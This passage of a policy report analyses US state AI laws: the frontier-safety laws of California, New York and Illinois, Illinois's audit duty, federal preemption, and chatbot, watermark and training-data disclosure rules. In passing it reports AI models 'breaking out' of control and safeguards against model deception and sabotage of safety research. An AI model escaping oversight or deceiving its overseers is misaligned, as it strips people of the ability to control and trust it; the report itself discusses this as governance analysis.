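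Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. One criticism, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), was that nobody could update its threshold as the technology changed, so the law might eventually cover routine development and miss smaller models with dangerous abilities. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that Newsom then convened a working group of experts to propose an alternative. Ziosi and colleagues call the group's approach "trust but verify". Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so they design their own safety practices and publish the evidence for them, and government gets some power to check their work.

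SB 53, also by Wiener, followed that approach. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. SB 53 did not restore the yearly audit. Pho reports that Wiener thought it was a mistake for the narrower law to leave out the OpenAI hack.

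New York started closer to SB 1047. Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* (2026) explains that the RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, applied to developers that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing. It barred them from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of serious harm. Governor Hochul signed it on the understanding that the legislature would change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint, in a memorandum, that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 the legislature replaced the whole article with one based on SB 53. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final act lacks the outside audits and whistleblower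 protections of earlier drafts and has lower fines than the original proposal.

Illinois restored the audit in July 2026. No other state has passed a frontier law of this kind. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counted three states with frontier laws in late October. New Jersey, which has been active on hiring software, was not among them.

The table below compares the enacted texts.

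| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as rewritten | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, with affiliates | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Same | Same |
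| Limits on reach | Yields to conflicting federal contracts | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York; exempts university research and a state computing consortium | None stated |
| Framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail" how it "handles" each topic | As California |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From January 1, 2028 |
| Registration | No | Every two years, plus a share of the office's costs | Every year, plus a share of the agency's costs |
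| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As New York |
| Who sues for it | Attorney general only | Attorney general | Attorney general only |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents; courts may award legal fees, and the company bears a heavy burden of proof | No provision | Protects the same staff, without the rules on fees and proof |
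| City and county rules | State law overrides those on catastrophic risk adopted since the start of 2025 | No provision | Only the state may regulate frontier models |

Law firms' summaries disagree about how many casualties New York's definition requires. The bill text from the New York State Senate (2026) specifies "more than fifty people", the same number as in the other two states. Summaries can also make the laws look more different than they are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists internal whistleblower reporting and the override of local rules among Illinois's distinctive features, but California's statute has both. California's wording on internal reporting is almost identical, including the monthly update for the employee who made the report.

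The penalties add up across states. A developer will normally publish one framework for the whole country, so one broken promise can violate all three laws. Once Illinois's framework duty begins in 2028, a first breach could cost up to $3 million in total and each later one up to $7 million. Those fines equal 0.6% and 1.4% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and the largest developers earn far more. The fines are probably a weaker deterrent than the publicity.

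### Why the texts came out alike

Callander and Harstad's model predicts that similar states will deliberately choose different policies so that none can wait and copy another's success. New York did the opposite when it dropped its own distinctive law before it took effect and adopted California's.

That does not refute the model, because its conditions hardly hold here. States in the model distort their policies only if a trial is burdensome enough to make waiting attractive. A frontier law puts very little burden on a legislature. Developers do most of the work, and New York and Illinois even charge them for running the state office. The legislature mostly spends time and political capital, and less of both if it copies a text that another governor has already signed. The model omits this saving, since each state in it bears the same burden whether or not another has gone first.

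The model also doesn't account for New York's decision to legislate at all, since California's law already makes developers publish frameworks that New Yorkers can read. New York did gain its own right to sue, its own copy of confidential documents, and probably some protection in case a court strikes down California's law or California's legislature weakens it.

The texts match because states copied from one another. The New York legislature's findings name "wildfire forecasting and prevention" among the benefits AI may bring New Yorkers, a phrase that also appears in California's findings, where it makes more sense. Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), introduced that February, followed California so closely that it included a public computing cluster, with CalCompute renamed ILCompute. The act that passed five months later kept the bill's title but dropped the cluster. Legislatures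 working independently on the same problem would not have arrived at these details, so this case avoids the doubt, common in research on policy diffusion, about whether similar laws were copied.

But copying does not explain why New York gave up a bill its legislature had already passed. Lobbying explains that better. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to industry pressure that conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. Lobbying is not the whole explanation, though, because the later laws added requirements. New York added faster incident reports, registration and higher penalties for repeat violations, and Illinois added the audit. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill anyway, so companies seem to value a common text enough to accept some additions. Their interests can also change. After the July attack, according to The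 Next Web, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had once fought.

A third explanation is that states expect Congress to act and want their own text to be the model. This fits the second half of Callander and Harstad's theory, in which states that foresee a national rule move towards the middle to improve their chances of writing it. The Daily Herald reported that when Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois act, he said "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation". That is some evidence, but a governor responding only to voters at home would say much the same thing. Lobbying probably decided which way New York moved, and copying made the result so exact. The hope of a federal rule may have helped keep the states aligned.

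The drawback of convergence is that no state has tried a rule against releasing an unreasonably dangerous model. Comparing states could not have shown whether such a rule prevents disasters, since people in every state use the same models. But a state that adopted the rule could still have learned whether an agency can decide what an unreasonable risk is, how long the decision takes, and whether a court will uphold it. Legislators learned only that the governors of two large states would not accept such a rule in that form.

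### What the first year has shown

California's legislature found in 2025 that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them did so consistently. SB 53 standardized the topics that frameworks cover but not the risk thresholds, so one company's "high" risk may not match another's. This makes the frameworks hard to compare, and nobody seems to have published a systematic comparison of those written under SB 53. Ziosi and colleagues say California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be, among other choices.

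New York will soon provide a small test of this question. On January 1, 2027, the state will start requiring developers to describe their practices "in detail", and its new office may also add publication requirements. A researcher could save each framework in December 2026 and check a year later whether developers have replaced general aims with numbers, deadlines and named tests. Developers are unlikely to write a vaguer version for California, so any change will be visible everywhere. The test is imperfect because some frameworks would have changed anyway. The Next Web reports that OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules because of its own models' breakout, and other companies have had similar incidents.

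The best-known allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent problems such as deception or the sabotage of safety research. The model had reached that level, and the Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before release. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and that a high cybersecurity rating did not trigger the safeguards by itself. It also conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report released with the model.

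The dispute exposes a weakness in rules that companies write for themselves. To win a penalty, California's attorney general would have to prove what OpenAI's sentence meant while OpenAI argued for a different reading. If a developer may use a model's safety report to settle an ambiguity, it can narrow a promise on the day the promise starts to matter. The statute requires a developer to justify any "material modification" of its framework but does not say whether a clarification counts as one. California could settle the question through guidance or an amendment, and it would be sensible to treat any clarification that reduces what the company has to do as a modification.

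No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public since then. Outsiders can infer little from this, for the same reason that they can infer little from an absence of incident reports. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted this difficulty in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). It points out that the law holds companies to their commitments but has no systematic way to verify that they keep them, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom's own judgement that the bill "does a little, not enough."

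The Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI had published both the promise and the model's risk rating. Published documents would not reveal a skipped test or a falsified log, so outsiders would have to rely on an employee to report it. The statute's special protection covers few employees. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final text protects an "employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A safety researcher qualifies. An engineer on the training team who notices that colleagues skipped a test probably does not, and a contractor does not because the text covers only employees. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations, but without the advantages in the new chapter, such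 as anonymous internal reporting with monthly updates. Illinois copied the narrow definition.

### How the Illinois audit works

The Illinois General Assembly addressed the problem of verification by requiring large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to check their compliance. The requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audit as the act's real novelty, because the earlier laws rely on documents that developers write about themselves.

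The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can protect its secrets by making the auditor work on its premises, restricting notes and copies, and requiring confidentiality. The auditor then writes a report, which must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations
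- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority
- who carried out the audit, how, with what information, and with what conflicts of interest

The lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the attorney general.

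An auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices and show competence, including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor and the company it audits may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. An accounting firm that hires a few specialists could qualify, as could a research organisation that learns to work to auditing standards.

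Finding enough qualified people will be harder than meeting the legal definition. The field is small, and the specialists who could audit a developer have often worked for one or may want to. Since working on Ziosi and colleagues' report, one author has moved to Anthropic, another to the California office that receives incident reports, and a member of the advisory group to OpenAI. Illinois requires auditors to disclose their staff's conflicts of interest, which helps, but it doesn't require developers to change auditors after some years or ban auditors from selling them other services. The developer also chooses its auditor, and none of the act's penalties fall on an auditor who does a poor job.

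The bigger limit is the audit's scope. It covers the section of the act on frameworks and transparency reports, so it mainly checks whether the company followed its own framework, not whether the framework is any good. The developer that revised its promise down to in-house tests would pass. An audit also gives every developer a reason to promise less, because an auditor could find it in breach of any specific commitment but hardly ever of a vague one like "we will consider outside testing where appropriate."

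An auditor would also have settled only part of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. With access to internal records, the auditor would see which safeguards OpenAI had in place on the day of release. The auditor would still have to decide what an ambiguous sentence required, and one who accepted the client's reading would report compliance. The recommendations could be useful here, since the auditor can publicly tell the company to rewrite the sentence.

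Two gaps in the act deserve attention before 2028, and the General Assembly could fix each with one sentence. First, the act requires developers to hire an auditor every year but sets no deadline for the audit, so a developer could be on its second auditor before anyone reads the first report. Second, state officials get access to the report "with redactions", under the same rules that apply to the public version. If a company blacks out the passage on how its controls failed, the attorney general may never see it.

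### What result would justify a national audit

Illinois's experiment has no control group, because its law will cover every large frontier developer at once. Officials can still learn whether the audit duty is workable and whether frameworks change after an audit. California's rules make the second question easier to answer because they require developers to publish and justify every material change to their frameworks within 30 days. By January 2028, there will be two years of dated changes from before any audit.

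The most informative comparison is between sections of the same framework that auditors recommended changing and sections they did not. In an invented example, five developers each cover ten topics, for 50 sections in all. Auditors recommend changes to 15 sections, and within a year the developers revise 9 of those (60%), compared with 7 of the other 35 (20%). Some of the gap would exist without the audits, because auditors criticise weak sections that a developer may already have planned to fix. Data from the two earlier years would show how often developers fix weak sections unprompted. A graduate student could do the real count in a few weeks.

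Whether revisions make a framework's commitments more specific or vaguer matters as much as how many sections change, so somebody has to read each revision and judge which it did. If audits lead developers to replace numbers with phrases like "where appropriate", the frameworks will get worse even though every audit report records compliance.

Illinois could learn more about how reliable audits are from two audits of the same developer in the same year, done by auditors who don't see each other's work, than from several years of single audits. If one auditor found four deviations and the other found none, a clean report would deserve less weight. The act doesn't give the agency the power to order a second audit, but a developer could volunteer for one.

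Congress would have good reason to require audits nationally if, after the 2028 and 2029 rounds:

- several qualified auditors were competing for the work and finishing on time
- they had found material deviations that journalists, watchdogs and regulators had missed
- developers had corrected these, and had not weakened their frameworks to avoid the next finding

A national audit requirement would not be justified if two rounds of audits found every company substantially compliant and changed nothing, or if a serious incident resulted from a failure in something an auditor had just approved. A mixed result is more likely. Auditors may be good at finding missing records but poor at judging whether a safety test was adequate. A national rule could then have auditors check records and government evaluators judge the tests.

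Other states, such as New York, can learn from the Illinois audit for free because Illinois makes developers publish the results. This free riding does little harm, since a second audit of the same five or so companies under the same standard would add cost and almost no information. If Michigan or Massachusetts passes a frontier law, it should accept the Illinois report. A state that wants to try something new could ask the same auditor a further question, such as whether the developer's thresholds are low enough to catch a dangerous model before release.

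### One federal rule or several state ones

The argument for a federal rule is strong on the merits. A developer makes one set of safety decisions for each model, and mistakes could kill people in any state. From 2028, three attorneys general whom Texans did not elect will enforce promises that Texans also depend on. Some judgements also require knowledge that states lack. For example, an official may need classified information about what makes biological weapons hard to build, and who is trying to build them, to decide whether a capability threshold is low enough. And if states go beyond requiring companies to publish promises and begin deciding which models companies may release, their rules could start to conflict.

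Even supporters of a national rule disagree about what it should require. The American Enterprise Institute's report argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Americans for Responsible Innovation opposes making SB 53 the national standard because it thinks the law is too weak for that. Ziosi and colleagues take a middle position, calling SB 53 a first step that can give federal lawmakers real evidence but should not be the last word.

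The case for the states rests on the laws they already have. Brookings describes California as the test bed for governing frontier models in the absence of federal action, and SB 53 as an attempt to make voluntary commitments enforceable. If Congress displaced the three laws today without replacing them, every framework would become voluntary again, and a company could drop a promise without telling anyone. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published frameworks but notes that the federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. That opposition makes it risky to assume that a good federal rule would quickly follow preemption.

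Both arguments can be right, because one is about who would ideally write the rule and the other is about what should happen until somebody does. A company can satisfy all three state laws with one framework, so the usual objection to leaving the matter with the states, that companies face a patchwork, has little force here. Companies therefore lose little by waiting for a good federal rule, but a great deal could be lost by giving up the state laws for a promise of one. A federal rule worth waiting for would at least keep developers' existing obligations, including the duty to follow their own frameworks, and would make somebody responsible for checking compliance.

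Until then, the states should use the same definitions, ten topics, transparency report contents and redaction rules. These are almost identical already, and different versions would make frameworks harder to compare. Registration should be uniform too. New York and Illinois ask for the same names, addresses, owners and contacts, New York every two years and Illinois every year, and there is nothing to learn from the different schedules. The confidential summaries of internal risk could go to all three states as one document on one schedule. Once all three laws are fully in force, separate quarterly summaries would mean twelve filings a year.

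States can usefully differ on how much detail they require in a framework, since the wording of New York's law and the state's rulemaking power let it ask for more. Only Illinois should require the audit until the first results are in. Whistleblower coverage is also worth varying. Starting in 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly anonymised account of reports from protected employees. If California extended protection to all of a developer's staff and contractors, those accounts would show whether the additional people had anything useful to report.

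The threshold of 10^26 operations will be the first test of whether the states can keep the same definition of "frontier model." California's Department of Technology must give the legislature its first recommendations on the definitions by January 1, 2027, New York's office can propose changes in its report a year later, and Illinois's agency can do so by 2029. If each legislature acts on its own agency's advice as it arrives, the term could have three different definitions by the end of the decade. The agencies would do better to publish one joint recommendation, and the legislatures to adopt the new threshold with the same start date.

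## Disclosure rules

Large frontier developers publish their frameworks mainly for officials and specialists. Legislators also write disclosure rules for everyone else, and they use one name for three different duties. A company may have to tell people that they are talking to an AI, put a mark in AI-made images and recordings that software can detect, or publish a summary of the data it used to train a model. (Notices about automated decisions on jobs, loans or housing belong with the rules on discrimination.)

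| Duty | Who receives the information | Form | Main laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot notice | The person in the conversation | Words on the screen or spoken aloud | Utah, Maine and twelve companion-chatbot laws, including New York's and California's | Utah, Maine, New York, California and Hawaii in force; nine more companion-chatbot laws start in 2027 |
| Content mark | Software, and through it viewers | Hidden data in an image, sound or video file | California SB 942, as amended | In force for AI providers; starts January 1, 2027 for large platforms |
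| Training-data summary | The public | A page on the developer's website | California AB 2013 | In force; a challenge is before a federal appeals court |

### Telling people they are talking to an AI

Utah and Maine have disclosure rules for ordinary commerce. In Utah, a business must disclose that it uses AI if a consumer clearly asks, and licensed professionals must disclose it at the start of high-risk conversations, such as those about medical or financial matters. Since September 2025, Maine has barred businesses from using a chatbot in a way that might lead a reasonable consumer to think it is human, unless they give clear notice. A similar California law, AB 1609, which Governor Newsom signed on September 28, 2026, will require companies to disclose whether a customer service representative is a chatbot (*Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards*, 2026).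 It takes effect in 2027, according to Focal News' *California's 2027 Law Blitz* (2026).

The companion-chatbot laws go further because they cover long, emotional conversations. New York's took effect on November 5, 2025. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* explains that operators must notify every user at the start of a session and every three hours after that, and face penalties of up to $15,000 a day for violations. California's law requires a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise take the chatbot for a human, but it also requires a reminder every three hours for users the operator knows are minors.

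Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that all twelve laws require a clear notice but differ on when it must appear. Some require it at the outset, and others require repeated or permanent notices. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that some states require hourly reminders for minors. A company could meet nearly all of these timing rules by keeping a permanent notice on the screen and adding an hourly reminder, which would take a few days of programming.

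Companies will spend more on working out which chatbots the laws cover. In *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*, Eichen calls coverage the most consequential difference among the states. Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any conversational AI service that is open to the public and mainly simulates human conversation. Most other states cover only chatbots that behave like people and keep up a relationship over several conversations. A general-purpose assistant might therefore need a notice in Nebraska but not in New York.

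Rules that apply only to minors are also burdensome because the operator has to know who is a minor. Most of the laws apply when an operator knows, or has reason to know, a user's age. Colorado and Georgia require operators to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate age, though Georgia limits the duty to cases where the risk justifies it. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes a dispute over bills that share Oregon's structure. An advocate for stricter rules calls some of their provisions on users' ages a "technical loophole", while the Chamber of Progress fears that Hawaii's version could push companies into verifying ages or collecting too much data. A legislature can avoid the problem, for the notice only, by requiring the same reminders for everyone, as New York did.

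States also differ on who can sue. Most leave enforcement to the attorney general, but Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) notes that Oregon and Washington let individuals sue for damages. This difference is worth keeping for a few years, because comparing states with nearly the same notice requirement but different enforcement would show whether private lawsuits make companies comply more carefully.

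### What a notice does to the person who reads it

Legislators usually assume that a notice makes people more careful. Experiments have found large effects, small ones and none, depending on what the researchers measured.

The largest effect comes from a field experiment on sales calls. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong, Fang and Qu randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to calls from human workers or a chatbot. A chatbot that did not identify itself sold as much as experienced workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers hung up sooner and thought it was less knowledgeable and less caring, although its sales pitch had not changed. Whether this reflects informed choice or prejudice against a good service, sellers have a strong reason not to disclose,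 which supports a clear legal duty to do so.

Notices seem to do much less to protect people from persuasion. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. The researchers told some participants that an AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. About 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they would share it.

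Clark and Lewandowsky reached a similar result with fake video. In three experiments, participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many who read a warning that the video was fake, and believed the warning, still relied on the video when judging the person's guilt.

Labels can also make people doubt true information. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, ran two experiments with 4,976 participants in the United States and Britain. A label saying that AI generated a headline lowered people's belief in it and their willingness to share it, whether the headline was true or false. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling the headline false. Participants assumed that AI had done all the work, so a newsroom that used AI only to polish a sentence would unfairly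 lose trust.

All these studies tested a single exposure, whereas the companion laws rely on repeated reminders to people who may be lonely or in distress. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo (2026) argue that reminding such users that the chatbot is not human could deepen their distress. They did not measure this effect, but it concerns the people these laws aim to protect, and surveys of people reading headlines cannot settle whether it occurs.

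Lawmakers can test notices more easily than almost anything else in AI policy. Suppose new wording raises the share of users who realise they are talking to an AI from 80% to 84%. By the usual statistical standards, a state that tested each wording on about 1,450 users would have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. A popular chatbot gains that many new users within minutes. A legislature could approve two wordings and two intervals between notices, require large operators to assign them at random, and have the attorney general publish the results. Measuring rarer outcomes, such as whether a user in crisis calls a helpline, would take far more users, and operators would have to share data they now keep private.

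Comparing states is a weaker way to test disclosure rules than random assignment within one state. An operator can show different notices in Georgia and Florida, but it may find it simpler to show everyone the strictest one, which would leave no control group. Random assignment avoids this problem, as it did in the welfare experiments of the 1990s.

### Two labels that began locally

New York City began requiring chain restaurants to post calories on their menus in 2008. *Calorie Labeling and Food Choices* (Elbel, Kersh and colleagues, 2009) used receipts and survey answers from 1,156 adults at fast-food restaurants in low-income neighbourhoods. The data were collected before and after the rule began, in the city and in Newark, New Jersey, which had no such rule. About 28% of the New Yorkers who noticed the numbers said the information had influenced their order, but the receipts showed no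 detectable change in the calories they bought.

*Calorie Posting in Chain Restaurants* (Bollinger, Leslie and Sorensen, 2011) used richer data and found a modest effect. It compared Starbucks purchases in New York with those in Boston and Philadelphia. Calories per purchase fell by 6%, from 247 to 232, almost entirely because customers bought less food or lighter food, while their drink purchases hardly changed.

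Congress required menu labelling in the Affordable Care Act in March 2010, less than two years after the city began enforcing its rule, when the evidence was still thin and mixed. The restaurant industry supported the federal rule because it would replace differing local ones. States and cities may no longer impose different requirements on chains with 20 or more outlets, though they can still regulate smaller chains. The national rule did not take effect until May 2018, by which time restaurants and officials had ten years of experience with the city's version.

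The city's experiment with calorie labeling mostly showed Congress that the rule was workable. Restaurants could count the calories, fit the numbers on a menu board and stay in business. The evidence on diet gave much less reason for a national rule, but Congress passed one anyway. A legislator should expect the same with chatbot notices, since a notice that every company already displays is easy to require nationally even if nobody has shown that it helps.

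Vermont's law requiring labels on genetically engineered food took effect on July 1, 2016. It applied to any food sold in the state, even if the producer had no facilities there, as Gerken and Dawson point out. Opponents had warned that labels would frighten shoppers away from safe food. *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (Kolodinsky and Lusk, 2018) used more than 7,800 survey responses to compare opposition to such food in Vermont and in the rest of the country, before and after the labels appeared. Opposition in Vermont fell by 19% relative to the rest of the country. One possible reason is that people fear a technology less when they feel they can choose whether to buy it.

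The estimate comes from one small state and is based on what people said, not what they bought. Several national food companies had also decided to label their products everywhere, so some shoppers in the comparison group saw labels too. Even so, the estimate is the best direct evidence on the question that divided the two sides.

Congress replaced Vermont's labeling law within a month of its start, two years before Kolodinsky and Lusk published their study. The federal standard lets companies use a symbol or a code that shoppers scan with a phone instead of plain words on the package. Congress thus gave up the format that had reduced opposition before anyone knew about that effect. The study was possible only because the surveys in Vermont had started before the labels did.

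Nine companion-chatbot laws will take effect in 2027. Researchers can copy Vermont's method by surveying users in those states, and in some states without such laws, before each law takes effect. The surveys would cost little compared with the laws, and no later study could replace them. Congress would be wise to wait for the results before it sets a single disclosure wording. It could still adopt a national definition of a companion chatbot in the meantime.

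### One format for every marked file

California's SB 942 requires the maker of a generative AI system to hide information in the images, sound and video it produces. It does not cover text. The law took effect on August 2, 2026, and the legislature rewrote much of it 59 days later through SB 1000, which CalMatters reproduces in full. The hidden mark must now give:

- the provider's name
- the system's name and version
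- the time and date
- a unique identifier
- whether the system created or altered the content

Providers must make the mark extremely hard to remove, as far as technically feasible, and must offer a free tool that checks for it. Small edits such as cropping or adjusting brightness do not trigger the duty. Each day of violation can cost $5,000.

Other companies must keep the mark readable. From January 1, 2027, online platforms with more than two million monthly users must detect marks, show users what they contain, and not knowingly remove them. From the same date, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) bars websites that host AI systems for download from knowingly offering ones that leave no mark. The law applies to makers of cameras and phones from 2028.

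Every step in the chain depends on a shared format. Suppose a second state passed a law requiring its own format, and someone there used a tool that complied with that law to fake a video of an election official.

1. The tool writes the second state's mark into the file.
2. The user posts the video on a platform whose software reads only the format common in California. The software finds nothing it recognises, so viewers see an ordinary video. Under AB 2713, the 2026 act on platforms that CalMatters also reproduces, a platform need not act on marks that do not work with a widely adopted specification.
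3. The platform compresses the video for phones and discards the unfamiliar data. California's ban on stripping marks does not apply, for the same reason.
4. A viewer downloads the compressed copy and posts it on another platform, which can read both formats. It finds no mark, because the mark is gone.
5. A journalist runs the copy through the checking tools of several AI companies and gets no match.

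The platform that could read both formats gained nothing, because an earlier platform had already lost the mark. If 80% of platforms could handle a given format, a mark would survive three platforms in a row only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). A watermark embedded in the image itself would survive compression better than data attached to the file, but detecting it would still require the right software.

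Marking only some fake videos can do more harm than marking none, because viewers may assume that an unmarked video is real. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) found a similar effect with headlines. In one experiment, people were willing to share 29.8% of false headlines when none carried a warning. When some did, people were willing to share 16.1% of the marked false headlines and 36.2% of the unmarked ones. If two states required incompatible formats, many more fakes would go unmarked.

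California's SB 1000 requires marks that follow, or work with, "widely recognized industry standards" instead of setting its own format, and the legislature's findings call for a law that does not depend on one technology. The leading candidate is Content Credentials, a specification from a coalition that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. Because the statute names no standard, two rival ones could both qualify, and the problem could return even if no other state passes a marking law. According to Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the chairs of the group that drafted the European Union's rules on marking describe those rules as aligned with California's. Any state that adds a marking law should therefore copy California's reference to industry standards and its list of what marks must contain, and it would learn nothing by changing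 either.

Even one state can raise companies' costs by repeatedly changing its rules. On August 3, Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) told companies that they had to offer users an optional visible label. SB 1000 removed that duty, partly because the legislature found that visible and hidden information could contradict each other. The bill also removed the threshold of one million monthly users, so the law now covers small providers. The legislature had a sound reason to include them, since people making fakes will choose whichever tool leaves no mark. Small providers can reduce their costs by pointing users to someone else's checking tool.

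States could still differ on what viewers see, while the mark in the file stayed the same everywhere. California lets a platform display the information or link to another site that does, and few people are likely to follow a link. Another state could require the words "made with AI" beside the video. Platforms know roughly where their users are, so they could show the label in that state alone. Researchers could then measure whether viewers there noticed it and whether they also began to doubt real videos.

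### One summary of the training data

Since January 1, 2026, AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems that Californians can use to post a high-level summary of their training data on their websites. The summary covers twelve topics, including where the datasets came from, whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, when the developer collected them, and whether it bought or licensed any. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wonders whether a model trained on one of their drawings. The summary may name a dataset and the period of collection, so the illustrator would know where to look, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

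A developer needs only one summary for each model, and anyone in any state can read it. A second state that required the same twelve topics would add only a little checking. A state that required more would determine what developers disclose in every state, because information published in one is available in all. The other disclosure duties can be relaxed later without much harm, but if a legislature requires too much in the summary, repealing the rule cannot make the published information secret again.

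A second state's law also wouldn't show whether the summaries change how developers collect data, because there would again be no control group. It is still unclear how much detail readers need, but researchers could test this by comparing the state summaries with those written under the European Commission's template. Under that template, developers list the websites that supplied the most scraped text, covering the top tenth of all the domains they scraped by volume. Researchers could give illustrators and journalists both summaries for the same model and see which helped them find their own work. The remaining states can wait for the results. A state that wants to test something new could give creators a right to ask whether a developer used a particular work, which would show how many people ask and how much it costs to reply.

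### Whether the state can compel the words

Companies object that disclosure rules force them to speak. The First Amendment limits a state's power to do that, but in *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisement, the Supreme Court gave states more latitude to regulate commercial speech. A state may require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its own services if the requirement reasonably serves a state interest, such as preventing deception, and is not unduly burdensome. Courts review other disclosure requirements much more strictly. In 2018 the Court ruled against a California law that made clinics opposed to abortion post notices about the state's abortion services, which the clinics did not provide.

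Courts have tended to uphold short factual notices under this test. A federal appeals court upheld New York City's calorie rule in 2009. In October 2025 a federal judge in Manhattan dismissed a challenge to a New York law that makes shops disclose "this price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". A notice telling customers they are talking to a machine is at least as factual. A rule about when to repeat the notice is easier to challenge, because a company could argue that interrupting a conversation every hour is burdensome.

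Labels on political speech have done worse in court. California's AB 2839, a 2024 law on election deepfakes, required parody videos to carry a label in letters as large as any other text on the screen. A federal judge in Sacramento blocked most of the law that October, noting that the label would fill the whole screen of the video at issue, and struck it down in 2025. SB 942 avoids much of this problem by requiring the maker of the tool to hide a mark in the file.

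The main test of a disclosure law for AI developers is xAI's suit against AB 2013, California's training data transparency law. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI argues that the law compels speech and takes its property, saying that its training datasets are valuable because nobody else knows what is in them. According to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, Anthropic and OpenAI are already working to comply.

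On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. Mondaq's *When courts become the regulator* stresses that he did not rule that the law is constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports California's argument there that the law advances "an important governmental interest" in transparency. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports the state, arguing that large companies control what the public can know about these systems. The court heard the case on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28.

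In earlier decisions, the Ninth Circuit has both allowed and blocked disclosure requirements. In 2024 it blocked California from making social media companies report how they define hate speech and disinformation, and from making websites assess how their designs might harm children, because both duties forced companies to give opinions on contested matters. AB 2013 mostly requires factual disclosures. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that in November 2026 the court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but paused the duties to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. A simple distinction between facts and opinions does not explain that split, since indirect emissions are also quantities.

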